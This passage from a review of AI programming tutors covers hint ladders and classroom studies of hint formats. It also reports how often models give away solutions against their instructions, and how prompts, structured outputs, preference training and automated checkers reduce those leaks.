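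After three unsuccessful rungs, the tutor settles that one decision itself and moves on to the next. In the run-length program, the decision is when to write a run, and the three rungs could be:

1. "Your program writes a run in one place. When should it write one?"
2. "It writes a run when the character changes. Which run in `AAABB` has no change after it?"
3. "You count the people in each family coming through a door, and write down the number whenever a new family starts. What is missing from your notes at the end?"

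If none of these hints helps, the tutor explains that nothing follows the last run, so the function has to write it after the loop. For the next decision, what to do with an empty string, the tutor starts again at the first level of hint.

In an experiment, 131 adults each did one Python task with this tutor, one with a tutor that only asked questions, and one with an unrestricted assistant. All three ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

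| | Contingent tutor | Question-only tutor | Unrestricted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the tutor gave up the full answer | 6.1% | 16.0% | 59.5% |
| Sessions in which it placed its own text or code in the student's workspace | 48.1% | 9.2% | 23.7% |
| Average lines of code it wrote per session | 25.3 | 4.5 | 15.4 |
| Students' frustration, from 1 to 5 | 2.44 | 2.73 | 2.02 |

The question-only tutor revealed the answer more often because that was its only alternative to asking questions when a student gave up or had been stuck for long enough. The contingent tutor could reveal one decision and continue. Students found the contingent tutor less frustrating and reported putting about as much effort into working out their approach.

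The low figure for full answers can mislead, because the contingent tutor wrote more code than either of the other two. It wrote the code in pieces, usually after the student had made the decision behind each piece. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of the exercise, and it probably isn't if students are supposed to practise writing Python. The experiment can't show which tutor taught students the most, because it had no later test and the analysis included only people who completed all three tasks.

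The tutor's later questions were also less productive. Students resolved the difficulty after 37.0% of first questions, 27.5% of second ones and 21.8% of third ones. This is a good reason to end the sequence instead of repeating it.

A tutor needs some sign of success before it reduces its help, but students often didn't give a direct one. The student had answered the tutor's question before the reduction in only 282 of the 515 cases that Hou and colleagues examined. In most of the others, the student had just pasted in a revised plan or program. How much a student wrote didn't predict whether the reduction would last. Whether the student addressed the right decision mattered more. When students wrote about a different one, the tutor later had to settle 65% of the decisions still open, compared with between 20% and 34% when they wrote about the right one. The 65% comes from only 20 decisions,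 but it is a reason not to treat a long message as evidence of understanding.

A tutor that comments on submissions has firmer evidence because it can rerun the tests. If a student extends the range of the loop and the program crashes, the original difficulty remains, and the next reply can be one level more explicit. If the student adds the missing line without its guard, they have solved one problem but introduced another, so the tutor should return to a light hint.

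### When to show the solution

Tutors differ in whether a student who stays stuck ever reaches the answer. Pisan's tutor shows a full solution only if the instructor allows it. The tutor in *TutorTrace* (2026) first asks a question, then names a concept, then gives pseudocode with blanks, but it never gives code that runs. CoMeT always lets the student move past a decision eventually.

Revealing the answer after a fixed number of failed attempts can keep students who are stuck on one fault from abandoning the exercise or turning to a chatbot that gives out solutions freely. The main objection is that students who know the answer comes after three failures may fail on purpose. Counting an attempt only when the student changes the program or gives a relevant reply discourages this, although a determined student can still get round it.

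For ungraded practice, a reasonable default is to start with H3, move to H4 and then H5 if the student makes real changes without progress, and show the solution after that. Showing it sooner is also reasonable when the student lacks knowledge that no question can supply, or has already passed with a correct submission and wants to compare. Some learners seem comfortable with this order. In *Towards SocratiCode* (2026), a four-week design study for a school programming tutor, participants preferred small hints and several attempts over an immediate answer.

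Another approach is to ration solutions. Nygren, Leinonen and colleagues (2019), in *Experimenting with Model Solutions as a Support Mechanism*, let students at the University of Helsinki buy model solutions with coins they earned by completing assignments. Students could get enough coins for at most a tenth of the assignments. This makes students think about when they need an answer, but it gives the most coins to those who complete the most assignments, who probably need solutions least.

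The tutor can also show the solution in a form that leaves the student some work. A *Parsons puzzle* gives the student the correct lines of a program in the wrong order. *Personalized Parsons Puzzles as Scaffolding Enhance Practice Engagement* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized 80-minute classroom study in which students who asked for help got either a complete solution or a puzzle made from one. Struggling students who got puzzles practised significantly longer than those who got solutions. The extra time could mean more thinking or just slower progress, but *CodeTailor* (Ericson, 2024) describes a small experiment that also tested students afterwards. On the test, the 18 novices used more of what they had practised with a puzzle than of what they had practised with an AI solution.

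The puzzle for the run-length program would include the guarded line, and the student would decide whether to put it inside the loop or after it. A student who puts it inside can run the program and see runs appear too early. The next exercise can then give less help. *From Pilots to Practices* (2025), a review of personalized AI in computer science education, describes this progression from complete examples through partly completed problems to independent work.

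### Classroom comparisons of hint forms

Three recent studies compared different kinds of AI feedback in real courses. They recorded whether students solved the current exercise and how long it took, but none measured lasting learning.

Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, collected 6,693 submissions from 215 students, data that Wang later used. When a lab submission failed, the student received a short written hint, an AI-generated test case that the program should fail, or no AI feedback. For the hints, they prompted the model to briefly explain one important issue, without code changes or test cases.

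They estimated how each kind of feedback was related to the odds of eventually solving the exercise. The coefficient for hints was 0.84. The model uses the logarithm of the odds, so the odds ratio is *e*^0.84, or about 2.3 (*p* = 0.004). If 80% of students would solve an exercise without a hint, their odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying by 2.3 gives about 9 to 1, or 90%, so an odds ratio of 2.3 doesn't mean that 2.3 times as many students succeeded. At any given attempt, students with hints were also about 9% more likely to reach a correct program.

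For test cases, the coefficient was 0.20, an odds ratio of about 1.2, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.40). A third of the test cases were faulty or exposed no error, which partly explains the weak result, but even valid ones were not associated with fewer further submissions. A beginner who learns that `AAAA` returns an empty string still has to work out why, so a test case may be more useful with a question attached.

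The software assigned the conditions at random, but only failing submissions could trigger feedback, so Heickal and Lan describe the results as associations rather than effects. After a hint, 34.5% of submissions passed more tests than the one before, compared with 31.4% without AI feedback, but the differences between conditions were not significant.

Mihaylova and colleagues compared three forms of feedback with ordinary error messages in their web development course. Their main analysis covers 3,153 combinations of a student and an assignment, all solved within 30 minutes. They modelled the logarithm of the time from the first submission to the first correct one, so a coefficient *β* multiplies the time by *e*^*β* and the reduction is 1 − *e*^*β*. For feedback on a single issue, *β* was −0.214. Since *e*^−0.214 is 0.807, students needed about 19% less time. The number of attempts converts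 in the same way:

| Feedback | *β* for time | Less time | 95% interval | Fewer attempts | Eventually solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None from AI | – | – | – | – | 98.1% |
| One issue, with a fix | −0.214 | 19% | 9–28% | 9% | 98.5% |
| Up to three issues, no advice | −0.194 | 18% | 7–27% | 18% | 99.2% |
| Up to three issues, with fixes | −0.122 | 11% | 0–22% | 16% | 98.7% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the three forms is uncertain. Nearly everyone solved the assignments in every condition, so the feedback mostly saved time. Single-issue feedback reduced attempts by about 20% among advanced students but only about 5% among novices.

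The results are weaker evidence for clues than they first appear, because the single-issue feedback could still give away the solution. Under its prompt, the AI had to avoid code but give "one simple action" to fix the problem. The comment in the published example is an instruction to put quotation marks around a word, which is a solution in words. The version without advice is closer to a hint, and it saved almost as much time. Its published example still includes what the text of a link should be, because diagnosing such a simple fault also reveals the fix.

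A follow-up study, *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026), covered the course over three periods, with a newer model in each. Students who received AI feedback often did better on their next submission, but the pattern changed between periods. In the second period, students who received a diagnosis without advice solved exercises more slowly than those without AI feedback.

Comment length was more consistently related to the results. An additional 205 characters was associated with about half the odds that the next submission would be correct (*e*^−0.733 = 0.48). Models may write more about programs with more faults, so shortening comments wouldn't necessarily help, but a length limit is worth testing.

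The follow-up also looked at final-project steps on which students had no direct AI feedback. Students who had received feedback earlier in the same part of the course solved 95.6% of these steps, and the others solved 98.1%. Students chose whether to turn feedback on, and those who did already needed more attempts on project steps they had started before receiving any, so the difference doesn't show that feedback harmed them.

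The third study is more about what a hint covers than how detailed it is. In *Plan More, Debug Less*, Phung, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave 102 students in an online data science course three hint buttons, one each for planning, debugging and improving a working program. Students could request up to five hints per question. They requested 411 hints on debugging, 258 on planning and 56 on improvement.

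Students who requested planning hints solved more of the questions than those who requested no hints (*p* = 0.013). Debugging hints showed no such association overall. Students spent a median of 14.0 minutes on a planning hint before their next step, compared with 7.1 minutes on a debugging hint, and they rated planning hints higher. On harder questions, they asked for more debugging help but no more planning help.

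Since students chose their own hints, the association may reflect which students ask for each kind of hint. Students who plan may be better organized, and those who request debugging help already have a program that doesn't work. Hints were associated with better results only among the stronger students, perhaps because the hints were indirect questions that weaker students couldn't use. This is another reason to set a higher limit on how much hints can reveal to weaker students.

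A planning hint for the run-length exercise would come before the student has written any code. The tutor could ask the student to encode `AAABB` by hand and note what made them write down each run. The student would write `A3` on reaching the first `B` and `B2` on running out of letters, and might then plan for both cases.

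## Instructing a model to hold back the solution

A help ceiling is useful only if the model stays below it, and models often don't, as Heickal and Lan found with GPT-4. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) calls this failure *pedagogical leakage*, which it defines as disclosing the answer or a decisive step without permission, or narrowing the search so far that the student no longer works out the key step. The definition includes permission because the same text can be a mistake in a first reply but appropriate later as a worked example. The designer therefore has to tell the model what the student may see at that point, or structure the output so that software can remove the rest.

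### How often models give the solution

In spring 2023, Hellas and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 their 150 help requests and told it not to include a model solution, corrected code or automated tests. Even so, 99% of the responses contained code and 65% contained what amounted to a full solution. The researchers considered fewer than ten of the 150 responses fit to show a student unedited. One student had written only a few broken lines of a program for averaging long jumps, and GPT-3.5 replied with friendly advice followed by the finished program.

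A year after those figures, Jacobs and Jaschke (2024) reported much less code in *Evaluating the Application of Large Language Models to Generate Feedback*. Their practice website, Tutor Kai, built for an introductory course at the University of Siegen, used the original GPT-4 and a stricter prompt. Of 137 messages about three exercises, four (3%) contained code, but they counted only snippets longer than one line. The line missing from the run-length program, `out += s[-1] + str(count)`, would not have counted. One of their own exercises, returning the larger of two numbers, can be solved in a single line, so a message could have given the whole solution without being counted.

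Even at a rate of 3%, about 50 of the 1,684 messages Tutor Kai produced that semester would have contained longer code. If each reply carried the same independent risk, a student who asked for help five times on one exercise would have a 14% chance (1 − 0.97⁵) of receiving longer code at least once.

Small models can do much worse. In *Open, Small, Rigmarole*, Azaiz, Kiesler and colleagues (2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, which runs on an ordinary computer. They had it comment three times on each of 55 Java programs. Of the 165 responses, 146 (88%) contained a complete program, including all 99 about a simple loop. But they only asked for hints and never forbade code, so this result shows the model's default behavior.

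The clearest comparison of models comes from de Souza, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?*. Between April and July 2025, six judges played beginners learning the language C and worked through 25 exercises with each of three free chatbots. They sent five to ten messages per exercise, in which they gave wrong answers, asked for another explanation or wrote that they didn't know. The opening prompt told the chatbot to teach through examples and not to "provide immediate answers or solutions". The judges then recorded whether it had given the complete code anyway:

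| Model | Yes | Partially | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21.3% | 32.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.7% | 20.7% | 8.7% |

DeepSeek V3 often wrote out an imaginary lesson, including both the teacher's and the student's parts, before the judge had replied to anything. This may explain some of the solutions it gave away, because it wrote the student's answers itself instead of waiting for them. The judges' scores for the quality of the examples hardly differed between the three models, at 4.0 to 4.2 out of 5, so these scores alone would not have shown the difference in the table.

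Several companies now offer a study mode for their chatbots. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes OpenAI's Study Mode, which is meant to ask questions and give hints instead of the full answer, and Google's similar Guided Learning. Nobody had systematically evaluated them in live classes at that time. *TeachLM* (2025) reports dozens of informal conversations with both and with Anthropic's Learning Mode. All three tended to give away answers, but the testers did not measure how often. They had to type every conversation by hand because developers could not access these modes from their own software. The companies have since replaced the models used in these modes.

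Some lower leak rates come from outside programming. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) had 13 models of 1 to 120 billion parameters teach other language models. They prompted the teachers to give targeted feedback "without revealing the final answer". On mathematics problems and language puzzles, an LLM judge found leaks in no more than 5% of the teachers' replies.

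A model that is forbidden to give the final answer can still, in effect, give the solution in words. In an example from Cupiał and colleagues, the task is to work out how a coloured shape turns into a larger pattern. The teacher never shows the finished pattern, but it states the correct rotation for each of the four parts, so the other model only has to carry out the instructions.

None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026 commenting on beginners' programs, so a course team should measure how often its own model gives away the solution. The team can run the planned prompt on faulty submissions from earlier years and count the responses that contain solution code or describe the solution in words. If none of *n* responses does, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Even after a hundred responses without a solution, the true rate could still be almost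 3%. The team should repeat the test when the provider changes the model.

### Why the rates differ

Developers train chat models partly on people's judgements of which replies are most helpful, and a person who pastes in a broken function usually wants a working one. *Auditable Release Control* points out that training for immediate helpfulness doesn't specify when a tutor should ask a question, explain or release an answer. A small comparison by Hellas and colleagues fits this explanation. Given the same prompt and the same 30 requests, GPT-3.5 gave a full solution in 67% of its responses. Codex, which OpenAI built to continue code rather than chat, did so in 13%. But Codex also found fewer of the faults, so it may have been less able to write a solution.

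The wording of the prompt probably matters more. Hellas and colleagues' prompt asked for "suggestions on how I could fix my code" and then forbade the corrected code, which is the most direct answer to that request. Azaiz and colleagues asked for hints for correcting every kind of error. According to Jacobs and Jaschke, GPT-4 Turbo also included code almost every time in an earlier study that used the same prompt. Yet the original GPT-4, a slightly older model, seldom wrote more than a line of code under Jacobs and Jaschke's stricter instructions. The two models were too similar to explain this gap, but the wording can't explain all of it either, because the exercises and definitions of code also differed.

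A larger model doesn't guarantee that the solution will be held back. DeepSeek V3 is very large, yet it gave away the most solutions in de Souza and colleagues' test. The exercise can matter too. Llama 3.2 gave a complete program every time for the simple loop, but in only 47 of 66 responses for a more advanced exercise, a queue with five methods. Beginners' programs are especially prone to this problem because they are short enough for a model to rewrite in full.

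Including a reference solution in the prompt also increases the risk that the model will repeat it. When Hellas and colleagues included one, GPT-3.5 often explained it instead of the student's program, and was more likely to copy it into the response. Cupiał and colleagues also found more leaks when the teacher model could see the answer or full solution, mainly among the smaller models.

The reference solution can be worth this risk if the model would otherwise misunderstand the exercise. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiments, giving the teacher model the answer to a language puzzle more than doubled the other model's average success over ten attempts, from 0.151 to 0.331. For programming contest problems, where the teacher already had the test results, adding the reference solution raised average success only from 0.547 to 0.556. Current models can solve most beginners' exercises unaided,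 so test results are usually better to include in the prompt. If an exercise needs a reference solution, one model call can use it to write a short diagnosis, and a second call, given only the diagnosis, can write the hint. The diagnosis may still reveal the fix in words, but the second call has no finished program to copy.

### Forbidding code

A plain instruction not to give the solution adds only a sentence to the prompt and doesn't delay the response. The results from 2023 show that a model may ignore it, so some designers repeat it. For example, the prompt for CodeHelp prohibits example code, a corrected version of the student's program, and any code written for the student, and ends with a request for a response "without providing example code".

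A model told not to write code can still give the solution in words, such as "After the loop, add the last character and its count". A designer who wants the student to find the missing step has to forbid the model from revealing it, for example by telling the model not to say what the student should add, change or delete, or where. The prompt should also avoid conflicting requests, such as "help me fix my program".

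A ban on all code can also block useful help, such as showing `s[-1]` to a student who lacks only that piece of syntax. Lubin (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Support Individualized Learning*, adapted CodeHelp for a cybersecurity course that required efficient as well as correct programs, adding an "Allow Code Responses" setting that lets instructors lift the ban where code would help. A tutor with a hint ladder needs a similar setting for each reply, so that the prompt can forbid code in a first hint but allow it in a worked example.

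### Stating a goal and limiting the length

Jacobs and Jaschke gave GPT-4 a reason for withholding the solution. Their prompt describes a friendly teacher of first-semester students who gives brief feedback and explains concepts simply. It states the most important goal, which is to tell students "only enough so that they have to understand the problem themselves". It then forbids any code, including revised or suggested code.

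The goal guides the model in cases the prohibition doesn't mention. A rule against code allows the sentence about adding the last character, but the goal rules it out because a student who reads it no longer has to understand the problem. However, Jacobs and Jaschke did not test the prompt without the goal, so the low rate of code may have come from the repeated prohibitions or the request for brevity.

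A length limit works differently, by leaving no room for a complete function. Pădurean and colleagues' request for a hint of one or two sentences sharply reduced how often GPT-4 Turbo gave the fix, although the prompt also forbade answers and code. For the run-length program, an instruction that combines these ideas could read:

> The student should find the fault themselves. Choose one failing test. In at most two sentences, ask about something the program does on that test, using the student's own variable names. Do not write code. Do not say what to add, change or delete, or where.

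The prompt asks for variable names to keep the hint specific. It also asks for a question about a failing test, which gives the model something to write instead of a solution. A suitable response would ask what happens to the value of `count` after the last `B` in `AAABB`.

A two-sentence limit is as cheap to add as a plain prohibition, and shorter responses cost less to generate. But two sentences may be too few for a student who needs a concept explained, so the limit should rise with the maximum level of help allowed. The limit also doesn't stop the model from giving a short solution in words. The sentence that gives away the missing line has only ten words, and the code for a one-line repair would also fit within the limit.

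### Giving the corrected program its own section

Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez instead let the model write the corrected program, but told it exactly where in the response to put the code so that software could remove it before the student saw the response.

The prompt starts by telling the model that it is a teacher giving feedback on a function. It then gives the function's name, a description of the exercise and the unit tests. Three sample programs follow, each with the feedback the model should give, in the same format. The student's program comes last. The samples matter because a model tends to imitate the pattern in its prompt.

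For the run-length program, the feedback could look like this:

| Section | Content |
|---|---|
| Brief Code Explanation | 1. The function starts with an empty `out` and a `count` of 1. 2. The loop compares each character with the one before it. 3. If they are equal, `count` goes up by one. 4. If they differ, the function writes the earlier character and `count`, then resets `count` to 1. 5. After the loop, the function returns `out`. Is the function correct? NO |
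| Main Issues | For `AAABB`, the function returns `A3`. What does `count` hold when the loop ends, and what happens to that number? |
| Corrected Version | The student's function, with the guarded line after the loop |

The headings mark where each section begins, so a short program can split the response and show the student only the issues. Since the issues form a list, the program can show just one and keep the others for later. It can also compare the model's yes-or-no verdict with the unit test results and hold back the response when they disagree.

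Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez counted how often the models departed from this format in five exercises:

| Exercise | GPT-3.5 Turbo: code outside its section | GPT-4 Turbo: code outside its section | GPT-4 Turbo: extra sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated palindromes | 0.0% | 5.9% | 23.7% |
| Run-length encoding | 0.9% | 3.4% | 36.2% |
| Counting ones in a sorted list | 0.0% | 6.4% | 27.7% |
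| Rearranging a list around a value | 0.0% | 2.2% | 19.6% |
| Finding pairs with a given sum | 0.0% | 9.6% | 57.4% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never added a section; its highest rate was 0.8%. The stronger model followed the format less closely, mostly because it wrote more than the prompt asked for. These percentages cover all submissions, about half of which already passed their tests. A correct program needs no repair, so code may have appeared in the wrong place more often for faulty programs.

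Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez write that showing students only the explanation of the errors would completely prevent them from seeing solution code. Their own figures suggest that this is too optimistic, since some of the misplaced code may have been in that explanation. Still, the software should extract the explanation rather than delete the corrected version, because deletion would let through every extra section, along with any code inside it.

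Many providers now let developers restrict a model's response to a fixed set of named fields, which prevents extra sections. This restriction doesn't control what the model writes inside a field, so the text for the student can still contain the missing line of code.

Cupiał and colleagues used a simpler version of the same idea. The teacher model could reason about the mistake in one marked part of its output and had to put its feedback in another, and the software passed on only the feedback. When the software couldn't find the marks, it passed on the whole text. That may be acceptable in an experiment between models, but with real students it could reveal a solution from the model's reasoning. A tutor should instead generate a new response or tell the student that no hint is available.

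The format also doesn't stop the model from giving the solution in words. An issue that reads "the function never writes the last run after the loop" would be in the right section but still give away the answer. Teachers can reduce this risk by writing the sample feedback as questions and observations for the model to copy.

Removing the corrected program can also remove the only correct part of the response. In at least 20 of Hellas and colleagues' 150 responses, the explanation and the code did not match. One explanation attributed the problem to a line break, but the code below it fixed the real fault, a wrongly capitalized function name. Without the code, the student would have seen only the wrong explanation.

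This method takes more work than a plain instruction because each exercise needs its own prompt, with sample programs and carefully written feedback. The course also pays for a corrected program that students never see. Some students may trust the result less. In a survey of 11 students by Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez, some distrusted the feedback because it contained no code.

In this template, the corrected program comes last, so the model describes the issues before it has written a repair. Putting the program first could make the hint more accurate, because the model would already have worked out what needs to change, but it would also give the model finished code to copy into the hint.

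### Rewriting responses that contain code

Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues (2023), in *CodeHelp*, found that the models of the time could not reliably follow all their instructions in one prompt. They therefore divided the work. A student fills in a form with the programming language, the relevant code, any error message and a question. CodeHelp then processes the request in four steps:

1. One model call checks whether the student has given enough information and, if not, writes a request for more.
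2. At the same time, the main prompt produces two separate responses.
3. Software scores both responses, marking them down for blocks of code and for any terms the instructor wants to avoid, and keeps the better one.
4. If that response still contains a block of code, another model call rewrites it without the code.

Generating two responses helps because the same prompt can produce different results. If each response independently had a 30% chance of containing code, both would contain it only 9% of the time. In practice, an exercise that leads the model to include code once will probably do so again, so the improvement is likely to be smaller.

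CodeHelp rewrites the response because deleting only the code could leave sentences that refer to it. The version of GPT-3.5 that wrote the main responses was cheap but could not remove code reliably. A more expensive OpenAI model removed it in nearly all cases.

A request cost only about $0.002 at June 2023 prices, and Liffiton and colleagues estimated that 50 students could use the tool without restriction for a semester for less than $10. They expected GPT-4 to cost about 25 times as much. The rewriting step makes the student wait for another model call only when the better response contains code.

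However, the rewriting prompt can still give away the solution in words, because it calls for a version that "explains what the student should do" without the solution code. If the original response contains `out += s[-1] + str(count)` after the loop, a faithful rewrite will still include the step of adding the last character and its count there. A better instruction would be to replace the repair with a question about what the program does on a failing test.

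Short pieces of code can avoid the rewriting step because CodeHelp looks only for separate blocks of code, and its main prompt allows code within a sentence. One student wanted to remove a character from a word and had called `remove`, which doesn't exist for strings in Python. CodeHelp recommended `replace` and wrote out `word.replace(character, '')`, which the student could copy into the function. That may be reasonable help for someone who has never seen `replace`, because they can't work out the name of an unfamiliar function by thinking. But CodeHelp had no record of what the student knew, so it couldn't tell whether they had never seen `replace` or had forgotten to look it up.

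CodeHelp also treats every request as new and doesn't allow follow-up questions. Liffiton and colleagues chose this design because models are more likely to stray from their instructions as a conversation gets longer. It lowers the risk of a leak but rules out a hint ladder, since the model has no record of the hints the student has already received. A designer can still offer a hint ladder by storing the last hint and the current help ceiling outside the conversation and adding only these to each new prompt.

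Students kept using CodeHelp despite its restrictions. In a 12-week trial with a class of 52, about half the students used it in any given week, and seven made more than 100 requests. Of the 45 students who answered a survey at the end, 95% wanted it in future computer science courses, although only 63% agreed that it had helped them learn the material.

### Training on teachers' preferences

If training for helpfulness makes models give answers, training for good teaching might make them hold back. The usual approach starts with two responses to the same program. Teachers choose the one they would rather send, and the developer repeats this for many programs. A common method assumes that each response has a score, *r*, and that the scores determine the chance of a teacher preferring response A to response B:

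P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's score is two points higher, the chance is about 88%. The developer first trains a model to assign scores that predict the teachers' choices, then trains the tutor to write responses that score highly. Another method, *direct preference optimization*, skips the separate scoring model. It adjusts the tutor's parameters to make the preferred responses more likely, and the rejected ones less likely, than they were under the original model.

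If the rejected response in every training pair contains code and the preferred one never does, the tutor may learn only to avoid code and still tell the student to add the last character after the loop. Some pairs should therefore have no code in either response, such as a pair where that instruction is rejected in favor of a question about `count`. In other pairs, the full solution should be the preferred response because the teacher has allowed a worked example. Otherwise the tutor may keep withholding the solution after the student has earned it. Each example has to state the help ceiling, since the right choice depends on it.

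Teachers disagree about how much a hint may reveal, and even good training pairs don't resolve this. A tutor trained on the choices of both strict and lenient teachers will learn a standard in between, which may suit neither group. With a prompt, each instructor can set their own standard.

*TeachLM* argues that prompting alone can't make a model a good tutor and favours further training on data from real teaching. It attributes the study modes' faults largely to their reliance on written rules. But Google's Guided Learning already included LearnLM, the company's models trained specially for education, and it still gave away answers in the informal tests. Such training evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will hold back the solution, though the tests were too informal to show how much it helped.

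Training also takes the most resources. It requires many hours of teachers' time and either a model whose parameters the developer can change or a provider that offers training as a service. The developer may have to repeat the work when a better model comes out. For a single course, it makes more sense to start with a clear prompt and a separate field for the hint, because an instructor can correct both the same day. Training is more practical for a platform where instructors already edit AI comments before students see them, as they did in Tang and colleagues' study. Each time an instructor replaces a solution with a hint, the edit produces a new training pair, with the instructor's version as the preferred response and the model's draft as the rejected one.

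## Checking a response for solution code

Good prompts, separate output fields and training all make a model less likely to give the solution away, but some responses still contain it. A tutor can check each response before the student sees it. Ordinary software can do most of the checking, because it can find code and run it. Fixes described in words are harder to detect, and usually require a second language model to check for them.

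### What counts as a giveaway

A *giveaway* is a response that contains solution code or a solution in words when the help ceiling doesn't allow it.

A checker that rejected all code would reject many good hints. *Feedback-Generation for Programming Exercises With GPT-4* (2024) sorts the code in GPT-4's comments into several kinds, including variable names within a sentence, snippets with gaps, and copies of the student's program with corrections written into them. In a first reply about the run-length program, a checker might classify such content like this:

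| Content of the response | Example | Giveaway? |
|---|---|---|
| A name from the student's program | `count` | No |
| General syntax | `s[-1]` is the last character of `s` | Usually not |
| Code for a different problem | The function that splits a string at commas | No, but it may exceed the ceiling |
| The missing line | `out += s[-1] + str(count)` | Yes |
| The whole solution | The corrected function | Yes |
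| The solution in words | "After the loop, add the last character and its count." | Yes |

Researchers define a leak differently, so their leak rates are hard to compare. For programming exercises, *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) counts only a complete working program, so a tutor may supply the missing line on its own. In its mathematics tests, the paper also didn't count a reply in which OpenAI's GPT-5 told a simulated student that the answer lay between 9 and 11. *SafeTutors* (2026), a set of tests for AI tutors, is stricter and counts any key intermediate step from the reference solution. This standard suits debugging better because a single step is often all the student was missing.

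### The checking procedure

The checker needs the response, the student's submission, the unit tests and a reference solution. The reference solution is safer here than in the tutor's prompt, where, as Hellas and colleagues found, the model may repeat it. The steps go roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. Find the code blocks and any code within sentences.
2. Parse each piece to see whether it is valid code.
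3. Insert each piece into the student's program and run the unit tests.
4. Compare each piece with the reference solution.
5. Ask an LLM judge whether the response states the fix in words.
6. Release the response, revise it, or cut the code.

If steps 3 or 4 find a giveaway, the checker can go straight to step 6.

Models usually mark code with special characters, which makes it easy to find. But they sometimes leave these out, so the checker should also look for signs such as `+=` or a function name followed by brackets. It should check within sentences as well as in separate blocks, since CodeHelp looked only for blocks and let code within sentences through. The tutor in *Scaling CS1 Support with Compiler-Integrated Conversational AI* (2024), which adapted CodeHelp's rewriting step, probably misses such code too.

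In a conversation, the checker should also keep the code from earlier replies. Zhao and colleagues often saw a tutor begin with guiding questions, move on to pseudocode and code fragments, and finally merge them into a complete program. Each fragment may be harmless alone, so the checker has to test them together.

Parsing analyses the structure of code without running it. *ACE-TA* (2026) describes a teaching assistant that parses students' code before running it, so that syntax errors don't waste a run. It makes sense to check a tutor's replies in the same order. A name such as `count` does nothing alone on a line, so the checker can ignore it. Pseudocode usually doesn't parse, so it goes to the judge. The checker should also skip any code the student has already written, since quoting it reveals nothing new.

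To test a complete function, the checker runs it in place of the student's version. It can test a shorter piece of code in every possible position. The run-length program has ten lines, with nine gaps between them and at most three levels of indentation, so there are no more than 27 places to insert a line. Replacing each line below the first in turn adds nine more versions. Short tests on all 36 take very little time. If the fault is a wrong condition, the checker should also try the piece in place of each expression in the program. It should run all these tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a time limit, because a misplaced line can create an endless loop.

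The checker should flag any piece of code that makes a failing test pass, even if the program still fails other tests. Suppose the tests use `AAABB`, `ABC`, `AAAA` and the empty string, and the student's program passes only on the empty string. Adding only the missing line after the loop makes the program pass the other three tests but crash on the empty string. A checker that flags only code that passes all four tests would let that line through to the student, although it is what the student was looking for.

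This rule would cause false alarms if the checker didn't skip the student's own code. The student's loop already contains the line `out += s[i-1] + str(count)`, and copying that line after the loop happens to give the right answer for `AAABB` and `AAAA`. Without this exception, the checker would flag a hint that only quoted the line.

### Comparing code with the reference solution

Some code fails the tests but still gives the fix away. The line `out += s[-1] + str(____)`, with a blank for the student to fill in, doesn't run, but it leaves almost nothing to work out. The checker can catch such code by measuring how similar it is to the reference solution:

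similarity = 1 − *D*(*a*, *b*) / max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two pieces of code, and |*a*| and |*b*| are their lengths. *D* is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one piece into the other. A similarity of 1 means the two pieces are identical. The calculation can use characters, but tokens (names, numbers and symbols) are better because spacing doesn't matter and a long variable name counts as one token.

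A checker that compares whole programs would flag a reply that repeats the student's own code and release one that contains the missing line. The student's program has 61 tokens and the repair adds 15, so the corrected function has 76. The similarity between the two programs is 1 − 15/76, or 0.80, although the student's is wrong. The missing line has 12 tokens, so its similarity to the whole corrected function is only 0.16.

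A better check compares each new piece with only what the reference solution adds. The missing line then has a similarity of 0.80 to the two added lines, and the version with a blank has a similarity of 0.92 to the missing line alone. The student's own line from the loop also has a similarity of 0.92 to the missing line, which is another reason to skip code the student has already written.

This comparison works best if the reference solution resembles the student's program. In *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write ten repaired versions of each program, kept those that passed the tests and chose the one with the smallest token distance from the student's. But similarity can't replace the tests, because a program can differ greatly from the student's and still pass them. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez found that GPT-4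 Turbo's corrected run-length programs differed from the students' originals by an average of about 55% of the characters. Many would look quite unlike a minimal repair, but nearly all passed the tests.

### Judging words and choosing what to do

A solution described in words can't be run, so the checker needs an LLM judge. The judge in *SafeTutors* has to quote or closely paraphrase the parts of the response that state results or reasoning, compare them with the reference solution, and decide whether they reveal the answer or a key step. Requiring a quotation makes the verdict easier for a person to check. For debugging, the judge could assess whether a student who followed the response would still have to decide what to add, change or delete, or where.

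Judges agree with people more closely on whether a response gives away the answer than on most other aspects of quality, but they still miss cases. Zhao and colleagues measured an average kappa of 0.81 between their judge and two human raters on 30 replies from mathematics tutors. Their judge only had to decide whether a reply revealed the final number, which is easier than recognizing a paraphrased fix.

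If the checker finds a giveaway, the tutor can write a new response after being told what was wrong. The checker then has to examine the new version. If that also fails, the tutor can send a hint the teacher prepared for the exercise, such as "Work through `AAABB` by hand and write down `count` and `out` after each step." Removing the code from a response is safe only when the code is in its own section.

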